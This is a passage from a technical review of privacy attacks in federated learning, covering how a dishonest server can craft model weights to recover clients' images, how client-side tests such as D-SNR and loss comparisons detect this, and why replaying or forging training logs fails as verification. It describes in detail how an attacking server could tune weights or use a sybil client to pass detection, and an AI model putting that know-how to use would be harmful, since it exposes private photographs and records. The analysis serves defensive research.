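The test works well against Wen and colleagues' attack. The original attack gives an infinite ratio because only one example produces any gradient. Garov and colleagues weakened the attack in steps to see whether it could avoid detection. At its strongest, the modified attack recovered an image from 77% of batches, but it both succeeded and passed D-SNR and a check for copying filters in only 4%. At its weakest, it recovered an image from 8% of batches and did so undetected in 1%. In the same comparison, SEER recovered an image from 90%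 of batches, and every success passed both checks.

The toy example above shows why SEER passes this test. The three gradients have lengths of 4.5, 6.7 and 3.2. Dividing the longest by the sum of the other two gives 6.7/7.7, or about 0.9, which is too low to alert the client. The longest gradient also doesn't belong to the stolen image. D-SNR also failed to flag the binning layer that Wang and Li plotted, because no single example dominates the whole layer. The same reasoning applies to trap weights. Geminio should be easier to catch when one picture matches the query. If two match equally well, the denominator for each includes the other, so the ratio stays just below 1. A client can detect this case by also computing the share of the gradient that comes from the two or three examples with the largest gradients.

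Models from an honest server sometimes fail the test too, for instance when a model has overfitted and only one example in the batch still produces a sizeable error. Carletti and colleagues count such alarms among the weaknesses of D-SNR, while Garov and colleagues regard them as correct, because the update does expose that example. Garov and colleagues have the better argument when a client is deciding whether to upload, but the alarm is false for an auditor who wants to know whether the server cheated.

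### Five trial steps

Wang and Li designed a test that compares the model with itself as it starts to train. Before normal training begins, the client takes five gradient steps on 128 randomly chosen examples of its own. After each step it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the weights and biases in a few layers that attacks tend to target. These are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer and, in a transformer, the first and last attention layers. It also records the outputs of up to three batch normalisation layers, where Wang and Li expect SEER to show itself. For each new value x, it computes a Z-score from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the earlier values:

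Z = (x − μ) / σ

If any Z-score exceeds a threshold, the client rejects the model. The procedure needs no earlier copy of the model and took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card.

The published evidence for this test is thin. Wang and Li trained an unmanipulated ResNet18 and found that its highest Z-scores rose during training, with peaks just below 4,000. They then applied Wen and colleagues' attack to a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The weights of the attacked fully connected layers scored about 2,160, well within the unmanipulated model's range. The batch normalisation outputs reached about 20 under the attack. Only the biases scored far above the unmanipulated model's range, at nearly 10¹¹.

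A threshold somewhere above 4,000 would therefore have caught this attack, but only because of how it changed the biases. A server that left the biases alone, or changed them less abruptly, might not have crossed the threshold. A client can also find Wen and colleagues' attack by counting zeros in the final layer. Wang and Li report no detection results for SEER, the attack that motivated their work, and they give no number for the threshold. They trained the honest model centrally, on one pool of data. In federated learning, each client has its own mix of data, so the scores of honest models could vary much more.

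The formula makes the scores hard to interpret, because a very large Z-score may mean only that a value had barely moved until then. After only a few steps, σ is calculated from a handful of values, which may be almost identical. If the average bias of a layer is 2.000 after one step and 2.002 after the next, σ is 0.001, and a move to 2.050 scores 49. The same move would score less than 1 in a layer whose average had varied by 0.1.

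### Comparing the model with an earlier one

The strongest detection results come from the tests that Carletti and colleagues combined with their weight inspection. The tests need a reference model, and Carletti and colleagues use the one the client trained in the last round it joined. The client runs both models on all its examples and compares the losses, because Geminio should raise the loss sharply on a few examples. It then compares the lengths of the gradients, because SEER's weights turned out to produce unusually small gradients.

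| Compared with the reference copy | Standard alarm | Conservative alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | above 10, and over 10 times the old value | above 25, and over 20 times the old value |
| Examples with a loss more than 3 standard deviations above the old mean | over 10% | over 50% |
| 95th percentile of the losses | over 3 times the old value | over 3 times the old value |
| Standard deviation of the losses divided by their mean | over 1.5 times the old value | over 2 times the old value |
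| Mean gradient length | down by over 50% | down by over 80% |
| Standard deviation of gradient lengths | down by over 20% | down by over 40% |
| Collapse of the mean gradient length | below a tenth of the old value | below a tenth of the old value |

The client refuses the model if at least two of the four loss conditions hold, or at least two of the three gradient conditions. A drop to below a tenth also meets the condition for a fall of more than 50% or 80%, so it triggers a refusal by itself.

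In the simulations described earlier, the combined check caught two learned manipulations, SEER and Geminio, every time. With 10 clients whose data differed, the false-alarm rate for SEER was 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For Geminio it was zero on all three. When the clients' data were alike, however, the check raised false alarms in 22.8% of honest rounds in the Geminio simulation on Tiny ImageNet.

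The loss comparison took 1.4 seconds for ResNet18 and 3.1 seconds for the larger ResNet34 on a data-centre processor. The gradient comparison took longer because it needs a separate gradient for every example under both models. A client can save time by running the weight tests first and stopping at the first failure.

#### An attacker that keeps the loss down

These results apply to the attacks as published. SEER's objective contains no term for the model's real task, so the manipulated model's poor performance on that task is expected. A server could add such a term and accept a lower recovery rate. Carletti and colleagues did not test this, though they expect future attackers to aim for normal-looking behaviour. Shan and colleagues had already anticipated that a client might examine the loss of each example, and they trained a version of Geminio that keeps those losses low.

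A rough calculation shows how such an attacker can pass the client's tests. Suppose a client has 64 examples with an average loss of 0.1 under its reference copy, and that gradient length is proportional to loss. The server's weights give one target picture a loss of 4 and the other 63 a loss of 0.001. The largest loss stays below 10. Only one example in 64 stands out, which is under 10%, and the 95th percentile of the losses falls. The average gradient shrinks by 36%, which is also within the limit. The relative spread of the losses probably raises an alarm, but the client ignores a single alarm. The model therefore passes, even though the target supplies more than 98% of the gradient.

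D-SNR would easily detect this model, which has a ratio of about 63. If the server targeted two examples, the model could pass both tests unless the client also checked the combined share of the largest examples. Running several tests together therefore makes an attack harder to design, if each test measures something different.

### Batch normalisation and local training

Every version of Wen and colleagues' attack that was weak enough to pass D-SNR recovered very little, which fits Wang and Li's claim that an attack cannot be both highly effective and well hidden. For learned manipulations, Wang and Li expect two features of real systems to defeat SEER, but they base this on SEER's design and published results and did not run the attack themselves.

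#### SEER without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales each value using the average and spread of the whole batch. As a result, the gradient of one image depends on the other images processed with it. SEER exploits this link to single out the brightest image in whatever batch the client happens to use, and nearly every batch has exactly one. Many newer models, including most transformers, normalise each example separately. The server then has to fix a brightness threshold in advance and hope that exactly one image exceeds it. If each of M images has a 1/M chance of doing so, the probability of exactly one is

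(1 − 1/M)^(M−1)

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, for large batches. Wang and Li conclude that without batch normalisation SEER's core mechanism no longer works.

By their own formula, though, the server would still isolate an image in more than a third of batches, which is serious for the people photographed even if it is a poor benchmark result. Garov and colleagues tried a related version with a fixed threshold and recovered an image from 54% of batches when targeting bright images and 62% when targeting dark ones. However, they normalised brightness within each batch before applying the threshold, and their network still contained batch normalisation, so these figures do not show what would happen without it.

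Geminio is stronger evidence against the argument because it worked better on a vision transformer, which normally has no batch normalisation, than on ResNet34, which does. Removing batch normalisation layers may weaken SEER, but it does not protect a client from learned manipulations in general.

#### Several local steps

Wang and Li's second argument is that federated averaging weakens the attack, because each local training step moves the weights towards the client's real task and away from the values the server chose. They point to an experiment in which Garov and colleagues trained a SEER model for further rounds before attacking. Recovery was 89% after three rounds, 26% after four and 6% after five. Wang and Li expect local training to weaken the attack much more than these extra rounds did.

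A less reassuring result from the same experiment is that recovery was still 91% after a single round with a learning rate five times as high. The set-up also differs from federated averaging. Garov and colleagues decoded a gradient that clients computed after the extra training, whereas a client in federated averaging returns the sum of all its steps, including a first step computed with the server's weights exactly as they arrived. That first step is difficult for the server to decode because later steps and other batches are mixed in with it.

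A server can reduce this mixing because it usually sets the learning rate. Shan and colleagues gave a client 256 images, which it processed in 32 steps of 8 images each. With a small enough learning rate, such as 0.000001, the weights hardly change, so the total update is close to a single gradient over all 256 images. Their attack, Geminio, recovered a clear picture of a safe in response to the query "storage for valuables". The attack weakened with more passes over the data, but less quickly when the learning rate was lower.

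Trap weights survived longer local training in fully connected networks, but not in convolutional ones. In Boenisch and colleagues' fully connected networks, the size of the local batches mattered more than the length of training. After one pass over MNIST images, the trap weights let the attacker recover 70% of the images with batches of 10, but only 28% with batches of 40.

Local training still makes attacks harder, and recent attacks mostly avoid it. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, from September 2026, and *No More Guessing* both consider only clients that return a single gradient. Local training protects a client most if the client's own software fixes the number of steps and a minimum learning rate, and rejects any training program that departs from them. Wang and Li's claim describes many known attacks on convolutional networks fairly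 well, but it does not hold for a client that accepts whatever learning rate the server sends.

### High loss without an attack

Tests based on loss can also raise false alarms, because a model from an honest server may perform badly on a client's data. For most classifiers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A new model that gives equal probability to each of 10 classes has a loss of 2.3 on every example. With the 9,502 words of the Gboard model described earlier, the loss is 9.2, already close to the standard alarm threshold of 10. The threshold has to suit the task and the stage of training, and a client has little basis for choosing one in the first rounds.

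A client whose data are all unusual, such as a person who types in a rare dialect or a clinic that treats one uncommon disease, will see high losses from a model that works well for everybody else. The loss can also rise when the server has done nothing different, because the client's data have changed. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a phone's owner may move abroad and start writing in another language. Garov and colleagues add that losses on individual clients can be noisy even while the overall loss falls steadily. SEER needs only one round, so the client cannot wait to see whether a bad result repeats.

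The choice of reference copy can also cause false alarms, because a model that the client has just trained on its own data fits those data unusually well. Suppose that model's losses average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The next global model incorporates what other clients learned, and its losses on the same data average 0.3. Nearly every example's loss is now more than three standard deviations above the old mean, and the 95th percentile has more than tripled. These results meet two of the conditions for refusal, so the client refuses a legitimate model.

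This may partly explain the many false alarms in Carletti and colleagues' simulations of binning. A client could instead save the global model before local training and compare it with the next one it receives. The comparison still becomes less reliable as the saved copy gets older.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a test detects 95% of manipulated models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and suppose the server attacks in one of every 10,000 participations. Out of a million participations, 100 are attacks, and the test catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

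95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

so about 1 alarm in 106 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. At the 7.3% that Carletti and colleagues measured for SEER on CIFAR-10, only about 1 alarm in 770 would be real.

The Japanese Gboard model described earlier had 19.5 million participations over its 3,000 rounds. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have caused about 195,000 refusals even if the server was honest. Nobody knows how often servers attack, and an occasionally malicious server can choose to attack very rarely, so a single alarm is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

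An alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real can still justify refusing to take part, if a leak would harm the client more than about 106 times as much as missing one round. Most phone owners would not notice a missed round, while a leak could expose a private photograph.

Alarms are much more informative when clients pool them. In an honest round with 1,000 clients, about 10 would raise an alarm. If the server sent the same manipulated model to all of them, about 950 would. Pooling does not help much when the server manipulates only one client's model, because one extra alarm is hard to notice among the usual ten or so.

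### After an alarm

A client that gets an alarm should return nothing from that round. Carletti and colleagues' procedure for the weight tests also notifies the server, which makes sense if the server is honest and something has broken. A dishonest server could use the message to learn which weights fail and adjust its next attempt. Dropping out silently, as phones do whenever they lose their connection, is safer. The client can then report the alarm to an auditor or to other clients through a channel the server does not control.

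The client should also save the received model, the round number and the training program so that an auditor can run slower tests, including attempts to train a decoder for the suspicious weights. A model of 20 million weights takes up about 80 megabytes at four bytes per weight, which a phone can store for a while. If alarms continue over several rounds, the client can leave the training task.

Some clients may prefer to take part with more protection, for example by changing their batch size. A version of SEER trained for batches of 128 succeeded in 94% of cases at that size but in only 42% when the client used batches of 64. The client can also clip its gradients and add noise. Garov and colleagues found that SEER still worked on 84% of batches when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the clipping limit, but failed completely at 1%. However, they consider this kind of defence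 impractical because enough noise to protect the data also makes the update less useful for training.

Refusals also harm the other participants. A few missing updates make little difference in a cohort of thousands of phones, but in a federation of ten hospitals, each refusal removes a tenth of the participants. At the false-alarm rate of the worst binning simulation, more than three hospitals would refuse to take part in a typical honest round.

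The losses would also be greater for clients with unusual data. These clients raise more false alarms, so the model would learn less from them and keep performing badly on their data, which would cause further alarms. Making the test less sensitive for them would be risky, because attacks that select extremes, such as the brightest or darkest image, are more likely to expose people whose data are unusual.

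## Replaying the update when the data and the sampling are hidden

If a client has kept the previous global model, the direct way to check whether honest training leads from that model to the new one is to replay the round. The client starts from the old weights, repeats the round's training and compares the result with the weights it received.

In the simplest version of federated learning, the client can work out what the combined update must have been. Rearranging the server's update rule gives

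G = (W(t) − W(t+1)) / η

A client that knows the learning rate η can therefore compute the average gradient G. If it also knows the cohort size M, it can multiply G by M and subtract its own gradient to get the sum of the other clients' gradients. But it cannot tell whether those clients' data produced that sum or the server made it up.

### What a replay needs

Federated averaging has more parts to repeat, including the seeds of the random number generators. Anyone with these seeds can repeat the same random draws.

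| Needed for a replay | Who has it | Could the server publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights W(t) | Server and cohort | Yes |
| Learning rates, number of local steps, clipping limit | Server and cohort | Yes |
| State of the server's optimiser | Server | Yes |
| List of clients in the cohort | Server | Yes, but it reveals who took part |
| Each client's update | That client, and the server if there is no secure aggregation | No, because updates can expose data |
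| Each client's examples | That client | No |
| Batch order and seeds for local training | That client | No, and they are useless without the examples |
| Privacy noise | Whoever added it | No, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it |

Federated learning deliberately hides the examples, the updates and the noise. Under secure aggregation, the server does not see individual updates either, so even an honest server could not supply everything a replay needs. The list of clients sometimes has to be hidden too, because some differential privacy guarantees rely on nobody knowing who took part in a given round.

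The items the server can publish do allow one useful check. If every client clips its update to length c, and the server adds the plain average to the model, the weights cannot move further than c in one round. Overwriting a layer moves them much further. For example, a layer with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs has about 3 million weights. If these are close to zero and the server replaces them with random values with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model moves by about 0.5 × √3,072,000, or 876, while an honest round with a clipping limit of 1 could move it by at most 1.

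The limit is looser if the server's optimiser carries momentum over from earlier rounds. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, the weights can move up to ten times as far. Privacy noise adds some distance too. The check would still catch a sudden replacement of a layer, but not a server that shifts the weights slightly in each round.

### Sampling clients, batches and noise

Boenisch and colleagues listed random sampling among the obstacles to verification. A round involves random draws of clients, batches and noise, and some of these draws hinder a replay much more than others.

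The server randomly selects the clients for each round. It could commit to a seed before the round and reveal it afterwards, so that anyone with a list of the eligible clients could repeat the draw. This is difficult with phones, which become eligible and drop out all the time, because the server can claim that any client it left out had lost its connection. Even a provably fair draw would not show what the selected clients' data contained.

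Each client draws its own batches, and their order affects the result. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. One batch has the gradient w − 1, which pulls the weight towards 1, and another has the gradient w + 1, which pulls it towards −1. Training on the first batch and then the second moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The reverse order moves it to −0.1 and then to 0.01. A client can record its random seed, so anyone who has the examples can easily reproduce the batches and their order.

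Noise is a bigger problem because it has to stay secret. Suppose 1,000 clients train a model with a million weights and a clipping limit of 1, and the noise in the sum of their updates has a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. Averaging the updates reduces this to 0.001 per weight. Over a million weights, the noise adds up to a distance of about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, which is as far as the clipped updates can move the model. If a verifier had everything except the noise, its result would differ from the new weights by about that distance, roughly a million times the typical hardware error.

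Under central differential privacy, the server draws this noise itself, so it could replace the noise with a manipulation of the same length. A verifier that checked only the distance would accept the result.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a replay for cases where the trainer can show its data. The replay is meant to let a model's owner prove that they trained it, for example in a dispute with someone who stole the finished weights, and to let companies that outsource training check the work.

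During training, the trainer keeps a log. Every k steps it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. It also records which examples went into each batch, digital signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid log. Write θ_i for the weights at step i, x_i for the batch, and g for the training rule. The log is valid if, at every step,

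d(θ_(i+1), g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the distribution that the trainer named, because a thief could otherwise present stolen weights as a random starting point. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own log. To save time, the verifier then replays only the largest updates in each epoch, or pass over the data. Jia and colleagues reason that updates in honest training tend to be small, while someone who fakes a log with little computation will probably need a few large ones.

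This rule would also pick out a federated server that suddenly overwrote a layer. But a server operator who knew the rule could spread the manipulation over many small steps that nobody replays.

Researchers soon found ways to fake the logs. A 2021 attack used a technique from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a chosen output. The attacker adjusts a training example until one step from a chosen checkpoint lands close to the next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), from the laboratory that had proposed the scheme, introduced attacks that needed less computation.

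#### Why it does not suit federated clients

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop someone who has the final model but not the training log, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A cheating federated server would be different, because it runs the training and would write the log itself. They add that a successful replay shows only that a step is plausible, because different data could have led to weights within the same tolerance.

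Even a perfect log would not expose a simple attack in which the server sends one client altered weights, keeps the update that comes back, and continues training from the unaltered model. The altered weights never enter the log, so every replay succeeds. To rule this out, the client would have to check that the weights it received match a checkpoint in the log, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints.

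The verifier also has to see the training data. Jia and colleagues offer lazy verification for private data, in which the trainer publishes only signatures at first and shows the examples if someone challenges the model. This postpones the disclosure but does not prevent it. If each of E epochs has S steps, and the verifier replays Q stretches of k steps per epoch, it can expect to see this share of the data:

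1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

If training runs for 50 epochs of 1,000 steps and the verifier checks five stretches of 10 steps in each epoch, the verifier sees about 92% of the training data (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Phone owners would have to show their messages to a verifier to find out whether the server had been able to read them.

### Choosing natural data to imitate an update

If Boenisch and colleagues are right that natural examples can produce any gradient, a server could always find real data to explain a manipulated model. The idea comes from *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, with the Boenisch paper.

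Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker that cannot alter the training data but can control the order in which a model receives them. In one experiment, the attacker grouped examples with similar losses into the same batches. The best test accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%, depending on the ordering. Replaying the training would not reveal the attack, because every step is a correct calculation on genuine examples. The verifier would also have to check how the trainer drew the batches.

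The researchers then planted backdoors using only ordinary images. They computed the gradient that images with a trigger pattern would produce, drew 300 random batches of clean images, and trained on the batch whose gradient was closest to it. With batches of 32, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test images that carried a flag-like pattern. The rate was about 10% without an attack and over 99% when the attacker trained on altered images. A pattern of white lines, which altered the images by the same amount, worked 34% of the time. With batches of 128, the rates fell to 69% for the flag and 22% for the lines.

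These experiments tested how the model behaved, which is a much less demanding test than a replay. A gradient that points in roughly the right direction can teach a model to react to a trigger, and later batches can make up for errors. To pass a replay, the new weights as a whole must be within a small distance of the logged ones. Shumailov and colleagues call precise reconstruction of a batch intractable.

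#### A condition on the gradients

The paper also states a condition that Boenisch and colleagues' version omits. The gradients of the available examples must vary in every direction, meaning that their covariance matrix must be non-singular. Suppose a model has two weights and every natural gradient has the form (x, 2x). These gradients and their averages all lie on one line. If the attacker wants (1, 1), the closest it can get is (0.6, 1.2), about 0.45 away, however many examples it tries.

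A model fails this condition on any dataset with fewer examples than the model has weights, because the gradients of N examples vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. MNIST's 60,000 training images are too few even for LeNet, a small image network with 61,706 weights. The models that phones train can have millions of weights.

#### One number and a million numbers

The claim seems plausible when the model has only one weight. Suppose five examples have the gradients −1.0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the attacker wants an average of 0.30. The batch of 0.1 and 0.5 averages exactly that. With a tolerance of 0.04, two more batches would pass, since −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 average about 0.27, and all the examples except −1.0 average 0.325. Even with one weight, the attacker cannot produce every value, because no batch can average more than 0.9.

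With a million weights, the attacker has too few possible batches to match an arbitrary update. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000, which gives the attacker about 78 bits of freedom. Matching just the signs of a million arbitrary coordinates would take a million bits. Larger batches do not help much, because 1,000 examples have only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or 1,000 bits.

This count assumes an arbitrary target. In honest training, examples from the same source tend to push the weights in similar directions, so a forger has a better chance of imitating an update that came from real data than an arbitrary one.

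### Forging the log of an honest training run

Thudi and colleagues studied this easier case in machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model, for example after a request under European privacy law. A company could avoid this work by leaving the model unchanged and rewriting its training log. It would replace each logged batch containing the person's example with one that omits the example but produces nearly the same weights.

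Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist under certain conditions. Let σ² be the variance of the updates that single examples produce, added up over all the weights. For a random batch of b examples, the probability that its average update lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (bε²)

This probability approaches zero as the batch grows, so two large batches from the same source give almost the same update, even if they share no examples.

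The proof assumes that the forger can choose the batch size and draw new examples without limit. Its bound is also weak for small tolerances. If σ is 1 and the tolerance is one millionth, the bound on the probability stays above 1 until the batch has more than a trillion examples.

The researchers searched among random batches for the best substitute. For LeNet on MNIST, with batches of 1,000, the new weights were about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones. When they restricted the search to a pool of 1,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They concluded that neither the final model nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a company left out someone's data, so an auditor would have to verify the process itself.

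Thudi and colleagues forge only updates that honest training has already produced, which limits how far their result applies to a federated client. Their method works because large batches all give nearly the average update. A server that wants to pass off trap weights as the result of training needs an update far from that average, so larger random batches would make its search for a batch that produces the update harder.

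These papers also do not show that training on natural data can produce a model that exposes its clients' examples. Boenisch and colleagues raise the related idea of crafting extra training data to give the weights adversarial values, but only as a possibility.

### How close forgeries come

Thudi and colleagues did not ask whether their errors were small enough to pass for hardware noise. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) turned this question into a game. The verifier picks a random step from a training log, and the forger must supply a different batch of valid examples. An image, for example, must have pixel values between 0 and 255. The verifier then repeats the step with the new batch, and the forger wins if the result is within the tolerance.

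The researchers first measured how much honest repetitions differ, using four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, trained on tables, images and text. On the same equipment and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the difference never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet it was about 10⁻⁸, so even the best result from Thudi and colleagues would have been about a hundred times too large.

Suliman and colleagues then ran the forging attacks themselves:

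| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error compared with honest repetition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | About the same, or 10 times as large |

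Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit formats that speed up training, and bfloat16 is the less precise. Replacing one example is easier than replacing a whole batch because the other examples stay the same and dominate the average gradient. It is easiest when the model already handles the example well, because the example's gradient is then close to zero and the forger can swap it for another that also has little influence. Good substitutes are harder to find early in training, when losses are high.

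A company that wants to hide one person's record may therefore succeed occasionally. A server that has to explain a manipulated model has a harder task, because it has no honest batch to start from. It has to find a whole batch that yields an update natural data may never have produced.

These results depend on the verifier choosing a tight tolerance, which is difficult if the trainer used different equipment. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier that allows differences of up to 10⁻⁸ because its own graphics card repeats LeNet training that closely. It could reject an honest trainer's log from another card because the difference between cards can reach 10⁻⁶.

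Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued that a verifier should tolerate no error. They reasoned that an honest repetition with the same seeds, software and hardware gives identical weights, so any difference is a sign of cheating. They also proved that the existing forging methods could not reach an error of exactly zero. Suliman and colleagues agree that a strict verifier makes sense when the original equipment is available, and perhaps for medical models, but they consider it unrealistic as a general rule.

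That proof covered only the known methods, so Suliman and colleagues also asked whether any other batch could give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, they turned the question into a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most are not valid data because they contain impossible pixel values or labels. They suspect that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models, but have not proved it.

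#### Work from 2025

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. They considered all the data points whose gradient lies within ε of a target and measured the volume of this set. Under some assumptions about the model, and for small ε, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point. Roughly speaking, r counts the directions in which a data point can change with little effect on its gradient. For linear regression r is 2, so with images of 784 pixels the exponent is 391. The researchers extended the analysis to batches. They conclude that a forger would need highly unusual examples, which an auditor could find with statistical tests.

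The result is strong evidence that a forgery is unlikely to be found by chance, but a forger can search for one deliberately. Dixit and colleagues also assume that the data do not concentrate in a tiny part of the space of possible values. Real photographs may not satisfy this assumption, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The statistical tests require an auditor who can look at the examples.

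*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of unlearning with built-in defences against both known forging strategies: searching through random batches, and replacing an example with its nearest neighbour from the same class. Its definition of forging also lets the substitute batch differ in size from the original, which gives the forger more choice.

### A server that never has to show its data

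Boenisch and colleagues' conclusion holds despite these replies, but their argument from forging is much weaker than it first seemed. Nobody has shown that natural data can produce an arbitrary update to a large model, and the known forgeries of whole batches are easy to detect with a suitable tolerance. The client still cannot replay the update because it cannot see the other clients' data.

A forger needs substitute data only if a verifier asks to see a batch. A federated server can claim that the other clients' data produced the new weights, and the protocol gives a client no way to demand evidence. Making forgery harder therefore does not help the client, because it never sees the data.

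The server can also steer the result through a sybil. Suppose the five gradients in the earlier example came from five clients, so that their average is 0.06. The server wants 0.30 and controls the client that would have returned 0.9. It has that client return 2.1 instead:

(−1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.1) / 5 = 0.30

This works just as well with a million weights, because a sybil can return any numbers the server chooses. To choose them exactly, the server has to know or predict the other updates. If someone enforces clipping, it limits the damage. With a clipping limit of 1, the server could reach at most 0.08 in this example. But ordinary secure aggregation hides the sybil's individual update, so nobody can check that it is within the limit.

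A group of hospitals could get closer to a real replay, because each has its own data and can repeat its own local training. An auditor whom they all trust could watch this at each site, collect the updates, and check that together they account for the change in the global model. The server would have to disclose the state of its optimiser and any noise it added, and the auditor would see individual updates, which can expose patient data. A hospital that colluded with the server would have to produce patient records that would generate its false update, and published research on forging suggests that this would be difficult.

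With phones, such an audit would defeat its own purpose, because an auditor checking a single round of the Japanese Gboard model, with its cohort of 6,500, would need access to what thousands of people had typed.

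## Hardware that gives different results for the same training

An auditor who repeats a hospital's training on the same records may still get different weights. Even when the starting model, batches and random seed all match, the last digits of the result will often differ. Boenisch and colleagues list this among the reasons why a client cannot verify a model. How much it helps a dishonest server depends on the size of these differences and the size of the manipulation the server needs to make.

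### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

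(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of long sums. Each neuron adds up the products of its weights and inputs, and each gradient is a sum of contributions from a whole batch. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines their partial results.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why different GPU models give different results. These GPUs have different numbers of computing units and different amounts of fast memory, so software divides the work differently on each. Even a single GPU can give two answers if its threads add their results to a running total as they finish, because the finishing order varies. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of variation in software. Many programs choose among several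 versions of an operation by timing them, and each version may add in a different order.

Some differences have nothing to do with order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe three:

- **Fused instructions.** Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds the product first, the answer is 0. If it uses a fused instruction, which rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0029. Compilers make different choices for different chips.
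- **Numbers very close to zero.** Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.
- **Random numbers.** The same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Two runs that draw different random numbers separate at once, by much more than a rounding error.

### How the differences grow

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error is −w²/2, shaped like the top of a hill. The gradient is −w, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to 1.1w. If two copies of the model start 10⁻⁸ apart, the gap between them grows by 10% at every step, reaching about 0.00014 after 100 steps and about 1 after 193. If the error is instead w²/2, shaped like a valley, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9 and the copies converge. In a real network, the error curves like a hill in some directions and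 like a valley in others, and the gap grows in the hill directions.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on different GPU types with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and found that the weights still diverged steadily. The finished models can have about the same overall accuracy but give very different predictions on individual examples.

Rhyner and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Their results are in the table, under the single-step errors that Suliman and colleagues found for LeNet.

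| Model and data | Hardware compared | Steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 32-bit | The same graphics card, twice | 1 | About 10⁻⁸ between the weights |
| LeNet, 32-bit | Two different cards | 1 | Up to 10⁻⁶ between the weights |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit, web text | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 200 | Median 0.75% of the loss, at most 13.34% |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit, program code | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 200 | Median 1.19% of the loss, at most 20.10% |
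| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit, web text | One AMD GPU, and a run that moved between one, two and four | 200 | At most 4.2% of the loss |

The Qwen figures are large partly because the 4-bit format is coarse. In a separate test by Rhyner and colleagues, splitting the model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted words in the 4-bit format as in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Lower-precision formats therefore make replay harder. The two runs in the last row of the table matched exactly for the first 40 steps, while both used one GPU, and diverged at step 41, after the first change of layout.

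### Turning the error into a tolerance

To choose a tolerance, a verifier has to measure how much honest runs differ. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this in *TAO* for running a finished model, which is simpler than training one. They ran each model on several types of GPU and compared the output of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, between each pair of devices. They recorded the largest differences across 50 inputs and multiplied them by 3 as a safety margin. Typical differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

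The researchers then tried to cheat by changing the intermediate results of three models so that the final answer would change while every operation stayed within its tolerance. All of these attempts failed, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms.

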